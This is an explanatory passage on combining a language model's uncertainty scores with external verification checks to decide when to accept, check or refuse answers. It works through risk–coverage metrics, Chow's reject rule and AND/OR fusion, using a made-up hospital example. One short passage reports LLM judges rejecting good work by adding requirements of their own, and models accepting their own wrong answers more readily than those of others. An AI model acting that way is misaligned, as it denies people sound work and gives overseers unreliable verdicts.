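# Combining uncertainty and verification signals in one decision rule: when a hybrid beats either signal alone

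## Accepting, checking or refusing an answer: the decision and its scores

Selective prediction is the practice of letting a system decline a question when its answer is likely to be wrong. The system answers fewer questions but, if it declines the right ones, a smaller share of its answers are wrong. To decide which questions to decline, it needs evidence about each answer. An *uncertainty signal* is a score for how likely an answer is to be right, computed from the answering model's probabilities, stated confidence or internal activations, or from the agreement among several answers it generates to the same question. A *verification signal* is a score or verdict from a separate check of the answer, whether against documents, by running code, or by another model or a person. A model's check of its own answer is a borderline case. A *hybrid rule* is a decision rule that uses at least one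 signal of each kind.

A hospital might use an assistant to answer staff questions about drug doses. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, produces an answer. It then answers the same question ten more times, and the system groups these answers by meaning. If all ten give the same dose, that suggests the first answer is right, while a scatter over four incompatible doses suggests it was a guess. This spread of meanings is called *semantic entropy*. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) puts two answers in the same group when each entails the other. The assistant converts the spread into a confidence between 0 and 1, which is its uncertainty signal. For verification, it can search the hospital's approved medicines reference and have a second model judge whether the text supports the answer.

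The assistant can accept an answer and show it to the nurse who asked, check it by running the search before deciding, or refuse it and pass the question to a pharmacist. A refused answer need not be thrown away. In *When should we trust the annotation?*, Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) apply selective prediction to identifying molecules, and their system keeps rejected predictions as lower-confidence candidates that an expert can look at. The hospital assistant is made up, but *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025) discusses similar components, semantic entropy and retrieval from pre-approved sources, as layers of protection for clinical use.

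Checking costs time and computation, so it is easier to start with accepting and refusing alone.

### Coverage, selective risk and the curve between them

Suppose the assistant receives N questions, gives C right answers and E wrong ones, and refuses the rest. Its *coverage* is (C + E)/N, the share of questions it answers. Its *selective risk* is E/(C + E), the error rate among the answers it gives. A system that refuses everything has zero coverage and an undefined selective risk, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out. A low selective risk therefore means little without the corresponding coverage.

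*Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* put 706 questions about medical images to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images and text. The model answered each question 15 times, and the researchers dropped questions whose answers varied too much in meaning. Accuracy was 51.7% on all the questions and 76.3% on the 334 that remained, so coverage fell from 100% to 47% and selective risk from 48.3% to 23.7%. Judging from these percentages, GPT-4o had answered about 110 of the 372 refused questions correctly.

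That result is one point on the *risk–coverage curve*, for one cut-off. We get the whole curve by moving the cut-off. We sort the answers by confidence, accept them one at a time starting with the most confident, and record the selective risk at each step. The ten answers below come from the imaginary hospital assistant, and three of them are wrong.

| Rank | Confidence | Answer | Coverage if accepted down to here | Selective risk |
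| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.96 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.93 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.90 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.87 | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.85 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.83 | right | 60% | 16.7% |
| 7 | 0.81 | right | 70% | 14.3% |
| 8 | 0.45 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.25 | right | 90% | 22.2% |
| 10 | 0.15 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

Risk is 20% at 50% coverage, 25% at 80% and 30% at full coverage. The curve rises unevenly because risk jumps with each wrong answer added and falls as right answers are added.

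The *area under the risk–coverage curve* (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better. For a finite set of answers, it is the average of the last column, here 0.153. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, interpret AURC as the expected risk when coverage is chosen uniformly at random. With three errors in ten answers, the best possible order (all three errors ranked last) gives 0.065 and the worst gives 0.629. A random order gives 0.30 on average, which is the overall error rate.

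Errors near the top of the ranking add much more to AURC than errors near the bottom, because a wrong answer at rank 4 stays in the accepted set at every coverage from 40% upward. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, write AURC as a weighted sum over the wrong answers. The error at rank 4 has weight 1/4 + 1/5 + … + 1/10, or about 1.10, compared with 0.34 for the error at rank 8 and 0.10 for the one at rank 10. So the error at rank 4, the single *confidently wrong answer* (one to which the uncertainty signal gives high confidence), accounts for over 70% of the area.

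AURC has flaws as a measure for comparing methods, and many researchers also report the risk at a fixed coverage. For example, *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports it at 80% and 90% coverage, levels at which someone might plausibly run a system.

AUROC, another common measure, depends only on the order of the scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The table has 7 right and 3 wrong answers, which makes 21 pairs. The wrong answer at rank 4 scores below 3 right answers, the one at rank 8 below 6, and the one at rank 10 below all 7, so AUROC is 16/21, or 0.76. Unlike AURC, AUROC does not improve just because the model gets more questions right.

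### Ranking and calibration

None of these measures would change if every confidence in the table were squeezed into the range from 0.90 to 0.99, as long as the order stayed the same. But the assistant would then claim at least 90% confidence in answers of which only 70% are right. It would have lost *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the answers are right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* repeats the textbook example of a weather forecast. It rains on 30% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

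Conversely, a score can be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing among answers. Seven of the ten answers are right, so giving every answer a confidence of 0.70 is perfectly calibrated. But because all ten scores are the same, the AUROC is 0.5, and the assistant should expect 30% of the answers it accepts to be wrong, however many it accepts.

Luo and colleagues found the same divergence in trained models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open language model, by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. One version, RLCR, earned reward for right answers and lost some for any gap between its stated confidence and the outcome, which favours calibration. Another, RLSR, gained or lost more reward on answers whose confidence ranked higher, which favours ordering answers well. They measured calibration by expected calibration error, the average gap between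 stated confidence and observed accuracy, where zero is best. After training on questions that require combining several facts, RLCR had a calibration error of 0.05 and an AURC of 0.51 on test questions of the same kind. RLSR had a much worse calibration error of 0.24 but a better AURC of 0.44. At 10% coverage, RLSR was right 66.0% of the time, against 53.5% for RLCR.

At least on this data, RLSR is better than RLCR at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A lower AURC alone doesn't establish this, because AURC also falls when a model gets more answers right. Luo and colleagues therefore restricted the comparison to questions that all their trained versions got right or all got wrong. On those questions, RLSR's mean confidence was 0.37 higher for right answers than for wrong ones, while the difference for RLCR was 0.06.

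The same paper shows why recalibrating a bad score does not make it better at ranking answers. A third version, rewarded only for right answers, was badly overconfident on medical exam questions. The researchers applied temperature scaling, a standard repair that shrinks or stretches all confidences by one formula. The confidences moved into the range from 0.38 to 0.62, but accuracy at the strictest usable threshold stayed at 66.6%, because a rescaling that preserves the order of the confidences does not change the risk–coverage curve.

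Ranking determines how good the available trade-offs are. Calibration matters when someone has to choose among those trade-offs based on how bad each outcome would be.

### The reject rule

Let L be the loss from giving a wrong answer and r the loss from refusing, and let a right answer cost nothing. If an answer has probability p of being right, accepting it has an expected loss of (1 − p)L, and refusing it costs r for certain. Accepting is at least as good when

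(1 − p)L ≤ r, that is, when p ≥ 1 − r/L.

Suppose a wrong dose has a loss of L = 10 and troubling the pharmacist has a loss of r = 2. The threshold is then 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. At p = 0.9, answering has an expected loss of 1, which is less than 2, so the assistant should answer. At p = 0.7, the expected loss is 3, so it should refuse. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses, and if refusing is as bad as an error, the assistant should never refuse.

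Statisticians know this as Chow's rule. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, assigned weights to the errors, rejections and correct recognitions of machines that read printed characters, so as to minimise the expected loss. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name "selective classification" for the problem and focused on the trade-off between risk and coverage.

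In the table, the threshold of 0.8 accepts the first seven answers. One of them is wrong, so the total loss is 10 for the error plus 6 for three refusals, or 16. Answering everything would have given a loss of 30, and refusing everything a loss of 20. Accepting only the first three would have given a loss of 14, but nobody could know that without the answer key. Based on the stated confidences, the expected loss is 14.5 for accepting the first seven and 16.1 for accepting only the first three, so accepting seven was the better choice in advance, and the result was slightly unlucky.

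Costs, coverage and risk are tied together by simple arithmetic. The average loss per question is

coverage × risk × L + (1 − coverage) × r.

With L = 10 and r = 2, a system does better than refusing everything only if its selective risk is below 20%. At half coverage, the assistant in the table has a selective risk of exactly 20%, so its loss is the same as if it refused everything. The formula also implies that if two systems have the same coverage, the one with the lower selective risk always has the lower loss, whatever L and r are. Franc and colleagues prove a more general result. Whether the goal is to minimise expected loss, maximise coverage under a cap on risk, or minimise risk under a floor on coverage, the best policy accepts answers whose risk is below some threshold and, if necessary, chooses at random for those exactly on it. Only the threshold depends on the goal. A hospital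 that cannot put a number on L can therefore set a target coverage instead and still use a threshold rule.

Chow's derivation assumes that the true probabilities are known. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. Full calibration isn't necessary, though, because the assistant only needs to know which side of the threshold an answer falls on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that with a threshold of 0.8, the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96.

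Calibrated probabilities are hard to get for free text. A classifier can spread its probability over twenty labels, but there is no complete list of possible sentences, and many different sentences mean the same thing. Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Data to Say No*, give this as a reason why calibrated probabilities are often out of reach for image-captioning models, and use a separate model's score to decide which captions to reject.

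Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested whether models can decide when to answer if the prompt states the scoring rule. A right answer earns 1 point, a refusal 0 and an error −t/(1 − t), so answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. At a threshold of 0.8, an error loses 4 points. This matches the hospital's ratio, since a right answer there saves 2 compared with refusing and a wrong one loses 8. They gave such rules, with thresholds up to 0.9, to four frontier models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The models refused more often as the stated threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four ended with negative scores, so each would have scored higher by refusing every question.

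Without instructions, a model's threshold for answering can be far from anything its operator would choose. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates that Gemma 27B, an open Google model, is as likely to refuse as to answer when its confidence is 38.6%. With L = 10, this threshold would make sense only if the penalty for refusing were about 6. These results favour a rule outside the model that applies the operator's threshold to a good enough score.

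The quality of the score limits how good the decision can be. In the table, the answer at rank 4 accounts for 10 of the 16 units of loss, and any confidence threshold that refuses it also refuses the three right answers just below it. Suppose the search of the medicines reference flags only that answer, and the assistant moves it to the bottom of the list. Risk then falls from 20% to zero at half coverage, and from 25% to 12.5% at 80% coverage. The search alone would do much worse than search and confidence together, because it cannot rank the nine answers it passes. Five picked at random from those nine would have an expected risk of 22%.

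But the search might also flag the right answers at ranks 1 and 2, perhaps because the reference words the dose differently. If all three flagged answers then move to the bottom in their old order, the risk is 20% at half coverage and 25% at 80%. Confidence alone gave the same results, and the hospital has also paid for the searches. Whether a second signal helps depends on which errors it catches and which right answers it pushes down. The test is whether a rule that uses both signals makes fewer errors than the better signal alone at the same coverage and the same total cost, including the checks.

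## What uncertainty signals and verification signals detect and miss

Every uncertainty signal comes from the model that gave the answer. It can show that the model was guessing, but it can't distinguish a consistent mistake from knowledge. A verification signal can expose such a mistake if the check uses information the model lacked, or at least goes wrong on different questions. Checks also introduce their own errors and usually take more time or compute.

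### Signals from the answering model

Token probability is the signal that takes the least extra computation. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a probability. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer, which falls as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a four-token answer scores 0.66 and a ten-token answer scores 0.35, even if they mean the same thing. Taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities removes this effect, giving 0.9 for both answers. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, point out that such scores add no cost or delay, since the model computes the probabilities anyway, but that many model interfaces do not reveal these probabilities.

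Token probability measures a model's confidence in a particular wording. If the hospital assistant splits its probability between "500 mg" and "half a gram", its confidence appears low even though both answers are right. It may also assign a probability close to 1 to an outdated dose that it learned from many documents.

Sampling several answers and comparing their meanings fixes the problem of wording, though not the outdated dose. The simplest version generates m more answers and takes the share that match the original one. Semantic entropy instead groups all n = m + 1 answers by meaning and computes

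SE = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of answers in a group and the sum runs over the groups. Bouchard and Chauhan turn this into a confidence with the formula 1 − SE/log n, which is 1 when all answers agree and 0 when no two do. Suppose the assistant's eleven answers fall into groups of five, three, two and one. With natural logarithms, SE is 1.24, log 11 is 2.40 and the confidence is 0.48. It is 0.48 whether the answer that the nurse would see belongs to the group of five or is the odd one out, because the formula does not single out any answer. The match rate does: it is 4 out of 10 if the answer belongs to the group of five and zero if it is the odd one out. Both scores need ten extra answers per question, and semantic entropy also needs a model to compare their meanings.

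*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often the majority answer is wrong when most of a model's samples agree. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model with about the same overall accuracy, reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of those.

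More samples would not have helped with many of these errors. For 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 gave a consistent wrong answer to every participant who asked, even though participants wrote their own prompts. Some of this consistency reflected the position of the options rather than their content. When Ding reshuffled the options of 48 questions, the content of GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same for only 56% of them. A minority of the "errors" may also be mistakes in the answer key. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, but a smaller test with ten samples per question found similar results for Claude Opus 4.7, a newer model from Anthropic. At least 80% of its samples agreed on 88% of 48 questions, and 36% of those majority answers were wrong.

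Stated confidence takes only a few extra tokens and works with any model that follows instructions, but it often varies too little to be very useful. In *FirmCORe* (2026), a benchmark on collaboration between companies, the open model Qwen3.6-27B marked 90% of its Chinese-language predictions as high-confidence, and 32% of these were wrong under strict scoring. Some replies contain no usable confidence statement. Ding could read a confidence from GPT-4.1 mini's replies for only 3 of 50 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition.

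A probe on activations is a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is right from the numbers the model computes internally while answering. Training it requires a set of answers labeled right or wrong. Once trained, the probe adds almost no computation because it can work from a single answer, but it requires access to the model's internals. It learns whatever separates right from wrong answers in its training data, which may be the topic or difficulty of the question, so its scores can become unreliable on a new kind of question. Researchers have also combined probes with semantic entropy.

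### A reversal that was a scoring error

How researchers ask a model for its confidence and score its replies can completely change the result. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 20 models on 524 questions. After each answer, the model had to choose KEEP or WITHDRAW, and BET or NO BET that the answer was right. The two choices gave a score from 0 (withdraw, no bet) to 3 (keep and bet). DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, appeared to be right on 85.3% of all questions but on only 11.3% of the highest-scoring tenth. A system that used these scores to choose which answers to show users would have shown them mostly errors.

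Cacioli later withdrew this result in *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026). One group of 72 questions, described in *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026), let the model answer, ask for a hint or decline. R1 declined 71 times. Nearly all such non-answers came with KEEP and BET, and the scoring treated them as wrong answers given with full confidence. The original percentages fit this account, since they imply that R1 kept 95 answers, of which 71 counted as wrong.

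On the other 452 questions, R1 made only six errors, and its accuracy stays near 98% when coverage falls to 10%. It withdrew 95% of its right answers, so the KEEP/WITHDRAW reply would be a very wasteful filter, but six errors are too few to establish whether the reply carries any information. R1's bets tended to be higher on wrong answers than on right ones (AUROC 0.319), but this result depends on the same six errors.

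R1 did much better when it gave a number from 0 to 100. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.769 for this confidence on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. In contrast to R1, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 97% of its answers (*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, 2026), but its numerical confidence on MMLU had a similar AUROC of 0.765. Results from one prompt format on one set of questions are therefore poor evidence about other formats or questions.

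### Checks from outside the model

Checking an answer against a collection of documents requires a search and at least one more model call. This check can catch the outdated dose if the collection is up to date. It fails when the search misses the right passage, when the collection is wrong, or when the passage is about a different question. For example, the adult dose in the medicines reference would seem to support the assistant's answer even if the nurse had asked about a child. If no passage supports an answer, the answer may be wrong or the collection may not cover it.

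The most direct way to check a computer program is to run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Someone has to write the tests and provide a safe place to run the code. When a test fails, the mistake may be in the test rather than the program. Passing tests show only that the program works on the inputs tested, so a dose calculator that works for ten adults may still fail for a 3 kg baby. If the model that wrote the program also writes the tests, both may contain the same misreading of the task.

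A second model can answer the question without seeing the original answer, and the system then compares the two. It can also act as a judge, reading the question and the answer and giving a verdict. Judging often takes less work than answering from scratch, but it exposes the second model to the original model's argument. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes two common faults of judges that check work against a list of requirements. They let errors through by accepting a fragment of evidence as proof that the work meets a requirement, and they reject good work by adding requirements of their own.

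A human expert can use knowledge that isn't in any document, and may notice that the question makes no sense. But people are slow and expensive, and Bouchard and Chauhan note that many systems produce far too much text for anyone to review it all. A reviewer who sees a fluent answer first may also be swayed by it.

### A model that audits its own answer

Asking a model whether its own answer is right falls between an uncertainty signal and a verification signal, because it looks like a check but adds no new information. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested whether the extra question is worth asking, using five small open models and two multiple-choice benchmarks. ARC-Challenge contains difficult school science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that people may get wrong because of common misconceptions.

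Phalod scored each answer option by the log-probability of its tokens, either averaged or summed, and took the highest-scoring option as the model's answer instead of having the model write one out. Converting the scores to probabilities that add up to 1 over the options gives a confidence for the chosen one. The averaged and summed likelihoods therefore provide two baselines that need no second pass. For the self-check, Phalod showed the model the question and the answer chosen by the averaged likelihood, asked whether it was correct, and measured how much more probable "True" was than "False" as the next token. The table gives the AUROC of each signal.

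| Model | ARC: averaged | ARC: self-check | ARC: summed | TruthfulQA: averaged | TruthfulQA: self-check | TruthfulQA: summed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
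| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

For Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, the self-check raised AUROC to 0.886, from 0.555 with the averaged likelihood. With at most 10% errors, the model could answer 46% of the questions instead of under 1%. But the averaged likelihood is a weak baseline on this benchmark, hardly better than chance. The summed likelihood, which needs no second pass, let the model answer 33% of the questions at the same error rate. When the model answered 80% of the questions, the error rate was 23.5% with the summed likelihood and 27.1% with the self-check.

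The summed likelihood had a better AURC than the self-check for three of the five models on ARC-Challenge and for all five on TruthfulQA. This comparison doesn't isolate ranking quality, because AURC also depends on accuracy, and the averaged and summed likelihoods can choose different options. But an operator who can use the summed likelihood both to choose answers and to rank them gets both benefits, so the summed likelihood is still the baseline a self-check has to beat.

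On TruthfulQA, the self-check lowered TinyLlama's AUROC from 0.562 to 0.363. An AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones, and reversing the signal would give 0.637. But on ARC-Challenge, the same model with the same prompt scored 0.525, so reversing the signal would have made it slightly worse than chance. Labelled answers to the same kind of question are needed to tell whether a signal should be reversed. The self-check's wording also matters. When Phalod rephrased it as an audit, Qwen-1.5B's AUROC on TruthfulQA rose from 0.548 to 0.620, just above the averaged likelihood's.

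These models are small and dated, and Phalod tested only multiple choice, so the numbers don't show how today's best systems perform. Larger and newer models also have trouble checking their own work. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had Qwen3-235B score its own twelve candidate solutions to each of 30 AIME problems. Choosing the candidate with the best score was right on 30.0% of the problems, while choosing the most frequent answer was right on 36.7%. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) found that frontier models working on physics with altered laws overlooked their own earlier slips in 67% to 83% of the trials that contained one. There were only 6, 9 and 15 such trials for the three sets of laws.

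*Verification Mirage* (2026) gave models wrong answers to questions about medical images without naming the model that produced them. The models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, so general leniency alone doesn't explain why they accept their own errors. This is a reason to have a different model check the answers.

### Mistakes that models share

Checking an answer with a different model helps only if that model gets right what the answering model gets wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to four-option exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42%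 and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Models can share more wrong answers than random picking would predict because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. To correct for this, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used the errors of other models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Even after this correction, their 38 models shared more wrong answers than chance would predict. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the average was 0.167 for the pairs of models whose text was most alike, by a measure based on file compression, and 0.086 for the pairs whose text was least alike. Some of this excess comes from questions that are hard for every model, because the correction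 does not remove the effect of difficulty. These shared errors still matter to someone who relies on a second model as a check.

Faulty answer keys could also make different models appear wrong on the same items. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined this for rough numerical estimates by small models. Removing the items with suspect keys changed the shared error by only 5.3%. Errors correlated at 0.91 between two samples from the same model and at 0.59 between samples from different models, so a second model was a better check than a second sample, but still far from independent.

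The most recent models also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave 400 pairs of responses to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 and had each model pick the better response. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. If two judges each err 8% of the time, a correlation of 0.56 means that each is wrong on about 60% of the items the other gets wrong, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

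The correlation between a frontier model and a small open one was only 0.07, but the small models were right only about 66% of the time, so the low correlation does not make them better checks. Adding five of them to six frontier judges raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, but GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone reached 93.3%.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on difficult patient cases. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, a majority chose the same wrong option, but the benchmark was built around cases where such systems fail, so it will exaggerate how often this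 happens.

People may make more varied mistakes than language models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of the models' correlation would remain even if they reasoned independently, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

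There is also evidence that other models' answers can help choose among a model's candidates. Liu had four models from different companies solve each AIME problem once and used their majority answer to choose among Qwen3-235B's twelve candidates. This was right on 56.7% of problems, compared with 36.7% for choosing the most frequent candidate, and it found a right answer whenever the twelve included one. The other models may have known more, but Liu also compared panels matched for accuracy and attributes the gain to errors that differ between models.

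How much a second model adds seems to vary a lot with the task. All four models agreed on the same wrong answer in none of the AIME problems, 3% of the GPQA questions and 14.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Liu attributes the last figure to multiple choice, which forces wrong answers to coincide. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPQA has a lower rate despite offering only four options to MMLU-Pro's ten. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, the errors of three judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. Overlap depends on how often each judge errs, so these percentages are not directly comparable with a correlation of 0.56.

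In a hybrid rule, the second model matters most for confidently wrong answers, because the uncertainty signal already flags many of the other errors. In Ding's small sample, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of 46 GPQA questions. They chose the same wrong option on 10 of those 15, about twice as often as expected by chance. On average, each model's samples showed high agreement on these shared wrong answers. A system that consults a second model only when the first model's uncertainty is high would rarely check such answers, and if it did, the second model would confirm them.

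## Rules that merge two scores into one decision

The hospital assistant now has two numbers for each answer: a confidence u, from the agreement among its samples, and a check score v, from the search of the medicines reference. It must combine them into one decision. Some rules for doing this are fixed in advance, such as accepting only answers that pass both tests, and others are estimated from labelled answers. In theory there is a best rule, and comparing the simpler rules with it shows why some of them make more errors than one of the signals alone.

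### The best possible rule

A second score changes the probability in the reject rule but not the threshold, which still depends only on the loss r from refusing and the loss L from a wrong answer:

accept when P(right | u, v) ≥ 1 − r/L.

Bayes' theorem gives this probability in the form of odds, the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong:

odds of being right = π/(1 − π) × f(u, v | right) / f(u, v | wrong).

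Here π is the base rate, the share of all answers that are right, and f(u, v | right) is how common this pair of scores is among right answers. The second factor is the *likelihood ratio*, Λ, which is 8 if the pair is eight times as common among right answers as among wrong ones. The hospital's threshold of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4. If 70% of answers are right, the base odds are 7/3, so the assistant should accept when Λ is at least 1.7.

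The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem from 1933, shows that no rule can accept more of the right answers than the rule that accepts when Λ ≥ c without also accepting more of the wrong ones. The proof compares this rule with a rival that accepts no more of the wrong answers. Answers that only the Λ rule accepts have Λ of at least c, so switching to it from the rival gains a share of the right answers at least c times the share of the wrong answers it gains. Answers that only the rival accepts have Λ below c, so the switch loses a share of the right answers at most c times the share of the wrong answers it loses. Since the switch gains at least as many wrong answers as it loses, it must also gain at least as many right ones as it loses.

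The merged rule is compared against all rules on (u, v), including those that use only one score. It therefore can't be worse than the best rule on either score alone, leaving aside the resources the check uses. This guarantee assumes that we know how the scores are distributed among right and wrong answers. Fellner, Ulery and colleagues (2006), in *Fusion by Logistic Regression*, point out that the lemma holds for any number of scores, but the data become sparser with each score added, which makes the estimate of Λ less certain.

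### Accepting if both pass, or if either does

The AND rule accepts an answer only if it passes both tests, and the OR rule accepts it if it passes either. Both rules need nothing but a pass or fail from each signal. Let a₁ and a₂ be the shares of wrong answers that the two signals pass (false acceptances), and b₁ and b₂ the shares of right answers that they fail (false refusals). If the signals make their mistakes independently, the rates for the combined rules are:

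- AND: false acceptances a₁a₂, false refusals b₁ + b₂ − b₁b₂
- OR: false acceptances a₁ + a₂ − a₁a₂, false refusals b₁b₂

Suppose a strong signal misclassifies 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and a weak signal independently misclassifies 20% of each. Accepting an answer only when both signals accept it (AND) gives 1% false acceptances and 24% false refusals. Accepting it when either does (OR) gives the reverse. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, each rule is wrong 12.5% of the time, compared with 5% for the strong signal alone.

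The classic statement of this problem comes from biometrics, the recognition of people by their faces, fingerprints or irises. Daugman, in *Combining Multiple Biometrics*, imagines a test that wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 impostors and wrongly rejects 1 in 1,000 genuine users, and a weaker test with both error rates at 1 in 100. On 100,000 impostors and 100,000 genuine users, the stronger test alone makes 200 errors. Combining the two tests with either AND or OR raises the total to 1,100.

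Averages weight both kinds of error equally, but one is often worse than the other. In the 5% and 20% example, moving from the strong signal to AND prevents 4 false acceptances per 100 wrong answers and adds 19 false refusals per 100 right ones. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, AND is better only when a false acceptance does more than 19/4 = 4.75 times as much harm as a false refusal. At the hospital, giving a wrong dose does 8 units more harm than refusing it, and refusing a right one does 2 units of harm. The ratio is 4, so the hospital should use the strong signal alone. If 70% of the answers are right, there are more right answers for AND to refuse, and the break-even ratio rises to 11.1.

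These numbers come from the likelihood ratio of each possible pair of verdicts. The last three columns of the table give the probability that the answer is right, each for a different base rate.

| Passes | Share of right answers | Share of wrong answers | Λ | Base rate 30% | Base rate 50% | Base rate 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 76% | 1% | 76 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Strong only | 19% | 4% | 4.75 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
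| Weak only | 4% | 19% | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Neither | 1% | 76% | 0.013 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the best rule at base rates of 50% and 70% is to follow the strong signal and ignore the weak one. On questions so hard that only 30% of the answers are right, the best rule is AND. OR would be best if false refusals were the worse mistake. AND and OR are each optimal in some cases, depending on the base rate and how bad each kind of mistake is, so choosing one without considering these factors is risky.

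A weak check can also help if it is lenient. Suppose it fails only 2% of right answers but passes half of the wrong ones. On its own, it is wrong 26% of the time, compared with 20% for the check it replaces. But combining it with the strong signal under AND gives 2.5% false acceptances and 6.9% false refusals, an average of 4.7%, slightly better than the strong signal alone. Daugman also suggests using a lenient check, and says that under AND its false refusal rate must be below twice the strong signal's error rate. The formulas above imply a stricter limit. When both errors are equally bad, the weak check's false refusal rate must be below roughly (1 − a₂) times the strong signal's error rate, where a₂ is the share of wrong answers that the weak check passes.

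An uncertainty signal is usually a graded score with a movable threshold, not the fixed verdict assumed so far. Suppose each score follows one bell curve for right answers and another, with the same spread, for wrong answers, and that the 5% and 20% come from setting each threshold halfway between the two averages. The assistant could then get down to 1% false acceptances by raising the threshold on the strong score alone, which would refuse 17% of the right answers, compared with 24% for AND. An operator who compares AND only with the strong signal at its old threshold would miss this better option.

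Tuning both thresholds together also improves the AND rule. Tao and Veldhuis (2008), in *Hybrid Fusion for Biometrics*, search for the pair of thresholds that accepts the most genuine users at a given overall rate of false acceptances. If the signals are independent, the tuned rule is never worse than either signal alone, because the search can switch off a signal by setting its threshold so low that everything passes. In the bell-curve example, tuning cuts false refusals to about 15%. The tuned weak check passes about 60% of the wrong answers but refuses fewer than 3% of the right ones. However, tuning needs labelled data, so the rule is no longer fixed in advance.

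### Averaging the scores

A weighted average keeps the size of each score:

s = w·u + (1 − w)·v, and the system accepts when s is above a threshold.

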